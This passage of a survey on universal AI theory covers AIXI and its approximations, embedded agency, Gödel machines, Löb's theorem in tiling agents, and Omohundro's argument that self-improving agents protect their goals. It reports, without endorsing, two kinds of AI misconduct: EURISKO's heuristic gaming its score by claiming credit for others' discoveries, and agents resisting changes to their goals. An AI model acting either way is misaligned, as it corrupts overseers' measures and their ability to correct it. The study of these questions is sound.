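In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *a_k*. The environment then returns an observation *o_k*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r_k*, which is a number. In chess, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The agent runs for *m* cycles and tries to collect as much total reward as it can.

This would require only calculation if the agent knew how its environment worked. AIXI doesn't, so it considers every program that could be producing what it observes. A program fits the history if, given the agent's actions so far, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards the agent has received.

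Infinitely many programs fit any history, and they make different predictions about what comes next. AIXI weights them by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight, so AIXI keeps every program that fits but strongly favours short ones.

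Write *x_i* for everything the agent receives in cycle *i*, the observation and the reward together. The programs that would produce a particular sequence of these, given the agent's actions, have a total weight of

$$W(x_1,\dots,x_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1,\dots,a_m)\,=\,x_1,\dots,x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *q* is a program and *U* is the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward:

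$$\text{action in cycle } k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; W(x_1,\dots,x_m)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *W* is the weight of one possible sequence, and the brackets before it contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums average over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next.

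### An example with two buttons

Suppose the agent can press a left or a right button, and only three programs are possible:

| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The agent presses the left button and receives 1. Program C predicted 0, so it no longer fits. Program A has twice the weight of program B, which makes their probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

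If the agent has one press left, the left button is worth 1 and the right button is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so it presses left. With three presses left, it does better to try the right button first. If B is true, it presses right every time and collects 6. If A is true, it gets nothing from the first press, then switches to left and collects 2. The average is 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2 = 3.33, compared with 3 for pressing left every time.

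Nobody had to program the agent to be curious. It tries the unfamiliar button because it has time to use what it learns.

The real AIXI also learns by eliminating programs that make a wrong prediction. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, the squared errors in AIXI's probabilities add up to at most about 693 on average, however long it runs, so it can't keep making large errors forever. But this guarantee covers only predictions about the results of actions AIXI takes, and it may never find out what other actions would have led to.

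*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, because the same weights define both the agent and the test.

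### Why nobody can run it

AIXI would have to run every program to find out which ones fit the history. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. A computer could approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer, but there would be no way to confirm that its current choice of action was final.

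AIXI's definition deliberately ignores computing time. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter gives the example of an encrypted message whose public key determines the private one. AIXI needs hardly any further experience to read the message, although no practical amount of computing would find the key.

The same paper describes a computable version, AIXI*tl*. It compares candidate *agents* of at most *l* bits, each of which may run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each candidate proposes an action and states how much reward it expects to earn. Simply following the highest estimate would favour programs that exaggerate, much as EURISKO's scoring favoured the heuristic that claimed credit for others' discoveries. Hutter therefore admits only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate, judged by AIXI's own weighting of environments. The procedure is:

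1. Check every string of a chosen length, and keep the programs for which one of these strings is a valid proof.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. A program that hasn't finished gets an estimate of zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

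If some program within these limits acts intelligently and can justify its actions with high enough estimates, AIXI*tl* will do at least as well by this standard.

The time per cycle grows as *t* × 2^*l*. With *l* = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible programs. A machine that does 10^18 checks a second would need about 40,000 years for each unit of *t*, and each extra bit of *l* doubles that. One hundred bits holds only about twelve characters of text, so no interesting agent is likely to fit.

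That figure leaves out step 1, which happens only once but takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even if the proofs needed only 200 bits, checking them all would take roughly 2 × 10^39 years on the same machine.

Hutter calls the factor of 2^*l* "unreasonably large" and points out other weaknesses. A program might choose good actions without being able to prove how good they are. AIXI*tl* can also switch programs in the middle of a task, and the new program may be unable to continue the previous one's plan, just as a chess player who takes over someone else's game may not know how to continue it. The four-step procedure never changes, so AIXI*tl* is still a fixed program.

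### An approximation that plays games

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent that keeps the equation's structure but replaces the two parts that are hard to compute.

To learn, the agent uses decision trees instead of considering all programs. The trees predict the next bit of input from the most recent bits, up to 96 of them. A fast algorithm averages the predictions of all such trees, giving more weight to simpler ones, as Solomonoff's method does with programs. To plan, the agent samples hundreds or thousands of imagined futures before each move, concentrating on actions that turned out well in earlier samples.

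The researchers tested it on nine games without telling it the rules. Rewards differ between the games, so the scores for the first eight are not comparable with each other:

| Game | Task | Cycles of experience | Reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find the goal among four cells that look the same | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
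| Tiger | Listen to learn which door hides gold and which a tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Beat an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 |
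| Kuhn poker | Bet with a three-card deck against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

Several of these scores are close to the best possible. In the poker game, the maximum against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score. In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves, so nobody could average more than 0.67. In rock-paper-scissors, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper, because the opponent will play rock again. This plan averages exactly 0.25.

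Planning several steps ahead made a large difference in one game, extended tiger, where a simpler planner with the same learned model and number of simulations scored −0.97. The two planners did about equally well in most of the other games, so those games mainly test learning.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

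Veness and colleagues also ran two earlier general-purpose learning algorithms on the first eight games, though one of them couldn't handle tic-tac-toe. Their agent matched or beat both. This is good evidence that the equation can guide practical design, but weaker evidence that it leads to general intelligence. They chose the agent's memory length and planning depth separately for each game. They also made it take random actions while learning, because its short planning horizon gave it too little reason to explore. They didn't expect it to cope with real images or sound, since its trees can represent only a tiny fraction of the programs that AIXI considers.

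### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, as the length of a text depends on its language. This matters little for pure prediction. Translating programs from one machine to another adds a fixed number of bits, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. But AIXI's actions affect what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct a bad starting assumption.

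*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a poor choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, the paper constructs a reference machine with a very short program for a "dogmatic" environment. For the do-nothing example, this environment acts normally while the agent does nothing and gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else.

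Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and this environment has 99% of the total weight. Any action other than doing nothing then has an average value of at most 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects inaction to earn more than that. While AIXI does nothing, the dogmatic environment makes the same predictions as the normal alternatives, so its weight never falls.

With a similar machine, AIXI could predict only one bit in three correctly, while random guessing would get half right. One of the paper's corollaries is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

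The paper also weakens an older argument for AIXI, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same is true of every agent, because for any way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that behavior and punishes everything else.

The objection that nobody would choose such a perverse machine is hard to make precise, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. Requiring that the chosen machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with few extra bits would hardly exclude the dogmatic machine with the 99% figure, which needs only seven.

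Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does so, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine one picks. To do this, it must try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap it can't escape, because every action is then equally good.

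The objection does not affect AIXI's prediction guarantee, but it refutes the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent, because the choice of machine introduces a bias.

### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's original model, the agent and the environment are two separate machines, and neither can access the other's memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. But a real AI runs on a computer that someone can unplug, damage or reprogram.

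Suppose a robot running AIXI could rewire its own computer so that it would only ever turn left. The equation has a "max" at every future step, so AIXI evaluates the time after the rewiring as if it would still be choosing the best action. Some of its candidate programs describe worlds where its commands stop working, which roughly represents damage to itself. But none of them can contain AIXI's own calculation, because the programs are computable and AIXI isn't.

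Hutter had discussed part of this problem in 2003. A robot that starts to malfunction will receive less reward, so it has a reason to look after itself. But a robot with a flat battery stops without warning, before it can learn to recharge. He concluded that such robots need some built-in reflexes or a protected early period in which to learn. These measures address damage that the designers foresee, but not changes to the way the agent makes decisions.

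In 2012 Hutter thought AIXI would probably improve itself, since that would increase its reward. It is hard to see what it would improve, because it already has unlimited computing power and a faster version would choose the same actions. Self-improvement matters to an agent with limited resources that can reason about its own code, as the Gödel machine was designed to do.

### Universal agents inside their worlds

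The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as parts of a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a very simple environment, which just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever pick them itself. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in all environments without randomness.

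A harder problem is that AIXI needs more computing power than any world among its hypotheses can provide, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI. To learn about a world that contains itself, an agent needs that world among its hypotheses, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute met this condition with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. If giving any definite answer would make that answer false, the oracle answers at random. The agent and its hypotheses all use the oracle, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

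Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach, partly because a computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. They add that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, so how it would treat recursive self-improvement remains an open question.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical copies play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 points for cooperating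 with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it and argue that Solomonoff's weighting naturally leads to such reasoning. One short program can describe two similar agents, so universes that contain them get more weight.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the best one, but sometimes acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that with suitable settings it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. AIXI can't do this for margins below a quarter of the maximum reward, because it never acts at random. AIQI needs a grain of truth too, since its future rewards depend on its own later behaviour.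 The proof sets no limit on computing time.

Other models make the agent entirely part of its world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computer that can run any program, including the agent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a similar model in 2012. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, so damage and rewrites are easy to represent as changes to those bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this version captures every problem of being inside the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

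## The Gödel machine and the problem of trusting a successor

AIXI*tl*, the computable version of Hutter's agent, spends almost all its computation on a proof search that it cannot speed up. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program without this restriction. A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

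Proof is a much stricter acceptance rule than the trial periods that EURISKO gave its heuristics. One reason to be so strict is that small risks add up. If each rewrite has one chance in a million of ruining a program, a program that makes a million rewrites has a 37% chance of surviving them all. Another reason, from Schmidhuber, is that an agent can't test how a new way of behaving will turn out over its whole life without using up that life, but it may be able to prove the answer quickly.

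Schmidhuber's earlier systems relied on testing. They undid any change to themselves that hadn't been followed by faster gains in reward, and they solved some hard tasks that way. He considers the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory.

### A solver and a proof searcher

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The *solver* deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even AIXI*tl*. The *proof searcher* looks for a better version of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

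The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning what each instruction does to the machine's memory;
- the environment, as far as the programmers know it, which may be no more than "some computable process produces the inputs";
- the machine's own code, as it was at the start;
- the utility function, including rewards and the cost of computing;
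- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, using the same trick that lets a program print its own code.

The searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, whereas AIXI*tl* checks every possible proof. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line to save space. It can also copy part of the machine's current memory into the proof as an observed fact, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. Another instruction proposes a replacement program, and another checks whether the proof is finished. Only these instructions can alter the proof, so it can't contain an invalid step.

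The proof is finished when its last line is a *target theorem*:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t) > u(\text{don't switch at time } t)$$

Here *u* is the expected utility from time *t* onwards. The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it kept running its current program, including switching to a better replacement it might find later.

### One rewrite, with numbers

Schmidhuber suggests a simple environment in which the best plan is to keep pressing a lever. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns 1 point for each step in which it presses the lever. Its solver is AIXI*tl*, which earns nothing during its enormous set-up phase.

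1. Around step 4,000, a proof technique writes a replacement program that presses the lever at every step.
2. The technique proves that switching at step 5,000 would earn 995,000 points. It picks a time in the future because checking and switching take time.
3. It then needs an upper limit on what the machine could earn otherwise. Without the switch, the machine would continue its set-up and its search. It might find another replacement, but suppose that writing and checking one takes at least 100 steps. It could then earn at most 994,900.
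4. This gives the target theorem. The machine confirms that step 5,000 hasn't passed, waits for it, and starts the replacement.

The technique only required showing that the unchanged machine would have earned less, not working out how much it would have earned.

The new program has no proof searcher, so it will never improve itself again. Schmidhuber accepts this, and notes that some dull environments reward a machine for "becoming dumb". Elsewhere he expects more limited changes. A machine might give the searcher a larger share of its time, or have the solver run experiments. With a hundred years to run, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware. It could even change its utility function, provided the change scores higher under the present one.

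### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any switch the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because if waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

A switch is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what this particular searcher would otherwise go on to do, given its time and memory, so the term is weaker than it sounds. A much better program doesn't count against the switch if the searcher would never have found it.

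The theorem also assumes that somebody can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Consistency seems too weak a requirement, because consistent axioms can still be false. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that uses a litre of petrol an hour and has to find more before its tank is empty. Suppose it has three litres left and proves that a two-hour redesign of its search strategy would pay off. If the tank is leaking and loses two litres an hour, the robot will run out of petrol after ninety minutes, even though its proof is valid.

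Schmidhuber recognises that real hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with some probability. That helps with the kinds of error the designers foresaw. But someone still has to choose the set of environments over which the machine calculates its probabilities, and if that set leaves out the real environment, the calculation may not reveal the mistake.

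### Good rewrites without proofs

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms like these leave some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine will therefore miss some good rewrites, however long it searches. One can even construct environments in which it never proves any target theorem.

Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people routinely adopt improvements based on tests, without proof, and much of the progress in machine learning has come that way.

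The time the search takes is a more immediate problem. The searcher gives each technique a share of its time equal to the technique's prior probability, which shrinks with every added instruction. If the programming language has 64 instructions, a particular technique of 20 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10^36. At 10^18 steps a second, the searcher would need roughly 40 billion years for each step that the technique takes to run. Schmidhuber proves that this method has "an optimal order of complexity", but his proof leaves out constant factors, including this 10^36.

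Unlike AIXI*tl*, a Gödel machine can in principle reduce that factor by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first such rewrite using its original searcher. Programmers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, and Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which ones to add.

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) presented designs for building a Gödel machine. Two years later, in an interview with MIRI (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, 2013), Steunebrink called an actual implementation "currently ongoing work". He said programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save memory, then mostly gave it up because it caused so many errors. He hoped that automated reasoning had become good enough for a machine to decide when and how to modify its own code. No complete Gödel machine seems to have made a useful rewrite of itself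 since then, and later systems that use the name replace proof with testing.

### Löb's theorem

Faster computers would shorten the search, but they wouldn't help with a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it can approve successors that resemble it, generation after generation, the way one shape of tile can repeat across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving even one such successor.

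The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a set of axioms and proof rules, or *theory*, that covers arithmetic. "*T* ⊢ φ" means that *T* proves the statement φ. *T* can also express statements about its own proofs, including "*T* proves φ", which logicians write □φ.

It would be convenient if *T* could prove □φ → φ for every φ, which says that whatever *T* proves is true. Löb's theorem is that *T* can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway:

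$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

When φ is "0 = 1", if *T* could prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.

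1. If *T* proves ψ, it can also prove that it does so, by checking the proof. ψ says that φ follows from this, so *T* proves φ as well.
2. *T* can go through step 1 itself, which gives *T* ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives *T* ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But "□ψ → φ" is just what ψ says, so *T* has proved ψ.
5. *T* can check that proof, so it proves □ψ. With step 3, it proves φ.

### Three generations of agents

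Suppose an agent, A, operates the gates of a dam and must never flood the valley. It takes an action only if the theory *T* proves that the action is safe. A has designed a faster successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It seems obvious that A should approve B.

A can't check B's actions in advance and has to reason about them in general terms, because B will meet situations and find proofs that A hasn't. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about the extreme case, where the later versions are far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about them.

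From B's code, A can prove that B will open a gate only if *T* proves that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening it *is* safe, A must also prove that if *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe, for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. If *T* could prove it for every action, it would prove every action safe, including opening every gate in the middle of a flood. A therefore can't give B general approval, even though B is as careful as A, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

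The easy escape is to give each successor a weaker theory. Call the ordinary axioms of mathematics T0. T1 is T0 with added axioms saying that whatever T0 proves is true, and T2 adds the same about T1. Three generations might then go as follows:

- A uses T2. It can prove that whatever T1 proves is true, so it approves B, which uses T1.
- B approves C, which uses T0, for the same reason.
- C can still prove that particular actions are safe and operate the dam. But it can't approve a faster successor that uses T0, and there is no weaker theory in the series to hand down.

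Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give an example that starts at T7 and runs out after seven rewrites, which they find unsatisfactory. Starting at T1,000,000,000 would postpone the end for a very long time, but two agents that both use T5 still couldn't approve each other, and the most capable agents, which come last, would have the weakest theories. It is also odd that an agent must give up part of its mathematics to get a faster processor.

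*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats tiling as one case of a wider problem it calls robust delegation. To an agent that is part of its world, its future self is just another part of the environment. People trying to build an AI they can trust are in a similar position to A.

### A button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show what would go wrong if we gave the agent an axiom that everything its successors prove is true.

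An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it does nothing, its later self will either press the button or have proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts that anything its later self proves is true, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and that it can safely do nothing now. The agent reaches the same conclusion at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

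Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. With ordinary mathematics, the agent can't complete the argument, because it can't prove that its later self's proofs are true. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox, and anyone who removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox some other way.

### Is Schmidhuber's machine affected?

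In his list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber addresses what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes a rewrite only after proving it useful, and that this proof takes into account all the later rewrites that the first one leads to. He calls this one of the main points of the design. Löb's theorem also applies here. If the new program will make its own rewrites based on proofs in *T*, the machine has to show that those proofs will lead to good rewrites, but it can't prove in *T* that *T* is reliable.

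Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines "run afoul of the Löbian obstacle". They also describe a stranger difficulty, which arises because the machine has to prove that switching is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine can't prove that *T* is consistent. If *T* is inconsistent, anything can be proved in it, so an unchanged machine that found a contradiction might use it to "prove" that it should adopt the best plan there is. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that carrying on is worse.

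They infer that the machine can't prove *any* action strictly better than carrying on, which seems too strong. In the lever example, no step gives more than 1 point, so an unchanged machine gets at most 994,900 points, even if it proves contradictions. The machine can therefore prove that the rewrite is better. But the proof works because the new program only presses a lever, so nobody has to trust its reasoning.

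A faster proof searcher is a better test because a seed AI would need this kind of rewrite. Schmidhuber says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the small delay. But finding the same proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is a good idea. The machine can't adopt the faster searcher unless it can prove the searcher's value without having to answer that question.

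Humans don't face this limit, at least not in the same way, though Schmidhuber could reply that they do, as he does about other unprovable improvements. A mathematician who accepts *T* also believes what it proves, so she would approve the faster searcher at once. She could give the machine her belief as an extra axiom. It could then approve a successor that uses *T*, but not one that uses *T* with the extra axiom, which is the first step of the ladder from T0 to T1.

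None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, which applies only to switches that the machine has proved useful. The obstacle means that the machine will prove fewer switches useful.

### Ways around the obstacle

#### Trust in a limited class of statements

Fallenstein and Soares think one of Fallenstein's results is promising. It gives an infinite series of theories that prove only true things. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "at every time *t*, this check comes out right", where a computer can carry out the check. "The AI hasn't destroyed the world by time *t*" is such a check if the world is computable. An agent could use such a series to approve any number of rewrites.

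The goal "someone will press the button eventually" has a different form, because no check at any particular time could show that it is false. The restriction therefore blocks the argument for procrastinating. It still allows many ordinary goals, such as maximising a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, provided the agent can compute the rewards and the discounts.

This work deals with very simplified worlds. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends a similar proof to worlds described by a particular kind of causal diagram. Both results require the agent to first prove some convenient facts about its environment.

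#### Parametric polymorphism

Another proposal, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that it never specifies. Its axioms about trust say:

$$\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \big(\kappa > 0 \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

In words, if this theory proves something about κ, and κ is above zero, then the same is true of κ − 1. The axioms are trivially true for κ = 0, so everything the theory proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, and then for κ = 2, and so on. The theory can't prove that κ is above zero, so it can't derive □φ → φ, the statement that would trigger Löb's theorem.

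Suppose the agents at the dam act only if they can prove that the valley will stay dry for the next κ steps. If B takes over after one step, A can conclude that the valley will stay dry for κ − 1 steps after that. A itself checks the first step, which makes κ steps in all. A and B use the same standard, so the agents can keep handing over control in this way forever.

However, no agent in the series can use this argument to prove that the valley will *always* stay dry. A human observer can conclude this because she knows that the proofs hold for every value of κ. The method is also awkward for goals with no deadline, such as getting the button pressed.

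#### Probabilities instead of proofs

Real agents are seldom certain of anything, so replacing proofs with probabilities might remove the obstacle. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their system assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for φ lies strictly between two numbers, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system's information about its own probabilities can therefore be as precise as one likes, but not exact.

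The small gap prevents a paradox. Let G be the sentence "the system's probability for G is below ½". If that probability were below ½, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G. If it were above ½, the system would be certain that G was false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly ½, and the system can never rule out that it is slightly lower.

The paper shows that such probabilities exist but doesn't provide a way to compute them. Fallenstein later found that agents based on the system fall into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as agents that rely on proofs. So the problem has less to do with formal proof than with how much an agent trusts its later self.

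*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It can run on a computer, though very slowly. Eventually it also learns to rely on its later probabilities. If it determines that it will give a statement a probability above 70% tomorrow, it gives that statement at least about 70% today.

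That is a kind of trust between generations, and it provides much of what the tiling problem requires for beliefs. But an agent also has to trust its successor's decisions, and the guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't cover the early rewrites. *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a June 2018 post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

#### Successors that think but do not act

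*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, suggests that the second agent should only report its conclusions, and the first should decide whether to act on them. For a single machine, this could mean preventing it from rewriting some parts of its code.

Fallenstein and Soares divide the work similarly in their model. An intelligent but untrusted "suggester" proposes an action with a proof, and a simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof fails, the agent falls back on a default, such as doing nothing. The suggester can be arbitrarily intelligent because the verifier rejects invalid proofs. This also partly answers the objection that the search takes too much computation, since proofs no longer have to come from trying short programs in order. But the obstacle returns as soon as the agent considers building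 another agent of the same kind.

A reader's comment on the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggests a simpler approach. A could require that B act only on proofs in *T* and build only successors that do the same, without proving that B's actions will be safe. A can verify this by reading B's code, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The commenter noted that such agents could never improve their basic logic, and asked whether that was too severe a limitation.

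For many purposes it probably isn't, since mathematicians get a lot done without changing their axioms. But the agent would then follow the requirement because its programmers put it there, and couldn't justify it in terms of its goal. If an unusual situation made the requirement harmful, the agent would have no way to tell.

### Work since 2024

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends well beyond self-modifying machines. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe what an agent knows with standard rules, including the rule that anything the agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, like ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, that rule leads to a contradiction. The usual logics of belief also fail. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid Löb's theorem and, it argues, still reasonably describe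 human-like knowledge and belief.

Abram Demski, one of the few people still working directly on tiling, described his plans in *Seeking Collaborators* in November 2024, when he had no funding for them. He defines the problem more broadly than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did. In his definition, a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change them whenever both an agent and its successor have them. Using proof in a formal theory is only one property an agent might have.

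His later paper *Understanding Trust* argues that a desirable property will rarely tile by itself. For example, any argument that an agent will stay honest through every rewrite has to rely on other facts about the agent, such as how it makes decisions, and these have to survive the rewrites too. Demski therefore prefers to study whole designs, if only in outline. This makes the work harder, and a result for one design may not carry over to another.

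*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of working notes, considers an agent that can't predict its later choices perfectly. In its model, a prediction error carries over to the final result without growing. That is better than an error that grows at each stage, but the notes point out that it doesn't guarantee tiling. The agent would still have to reduce the error towards zero as it learned, and do so equally well for every self-modification open to it. The notes are informal, so the result needs checking.

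People disagree about whether a full solution is needed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* agrees that it matters for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but prefers research on systems with a "fixed meta level". In these systems, the learning algorithm would stay as people wrote it, while what it learned could become very powerful. AERA already has this structure on a small scale, and so does a neural network whose training procedure never changes. People would need to trust only one algorithm, which they could study for as long as they like. Trusting that algorithm is no longer enough once the system starts to help redesign it.

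## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor's proofs. But even a successor that reasoned perfectly would be a disaster if it had the wrong goals, because it would pursue them more effectively than the original agent could.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from change. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that appears unless the designers counteract it. If he is right, designers don't have to program a seed AI to keep its goals.

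### The argument for goal preservation

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro points out that an agent that rewrites itself to use a better algorithm benefits forever, but a small change to its goals could make it behave badly forever, as judged by its current goals.

He gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. Before it accepts a rewrite, the agent predicts what the new version would do. It rejects this one because burnt books score badly by its present goals. The new version would be satisfied with the fire, but the agent doesn't count that satisfaction because it judges the rewrite by the goals it has now.

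The argument has three premises:

1. The agent has goals explicit enough to rank possible futures.
2. It can predict how a rewrite would change its behaviour.
3. It judges that behaviour by its present goals, not by the ones it would have after the rewrite.

Omohundro allows for the first premise to become true later. Programmers may bury a system's goals in an algorithm, but he expects the system to write them out clearly so that its later versions will serve the same goals when they rewrite themselves.

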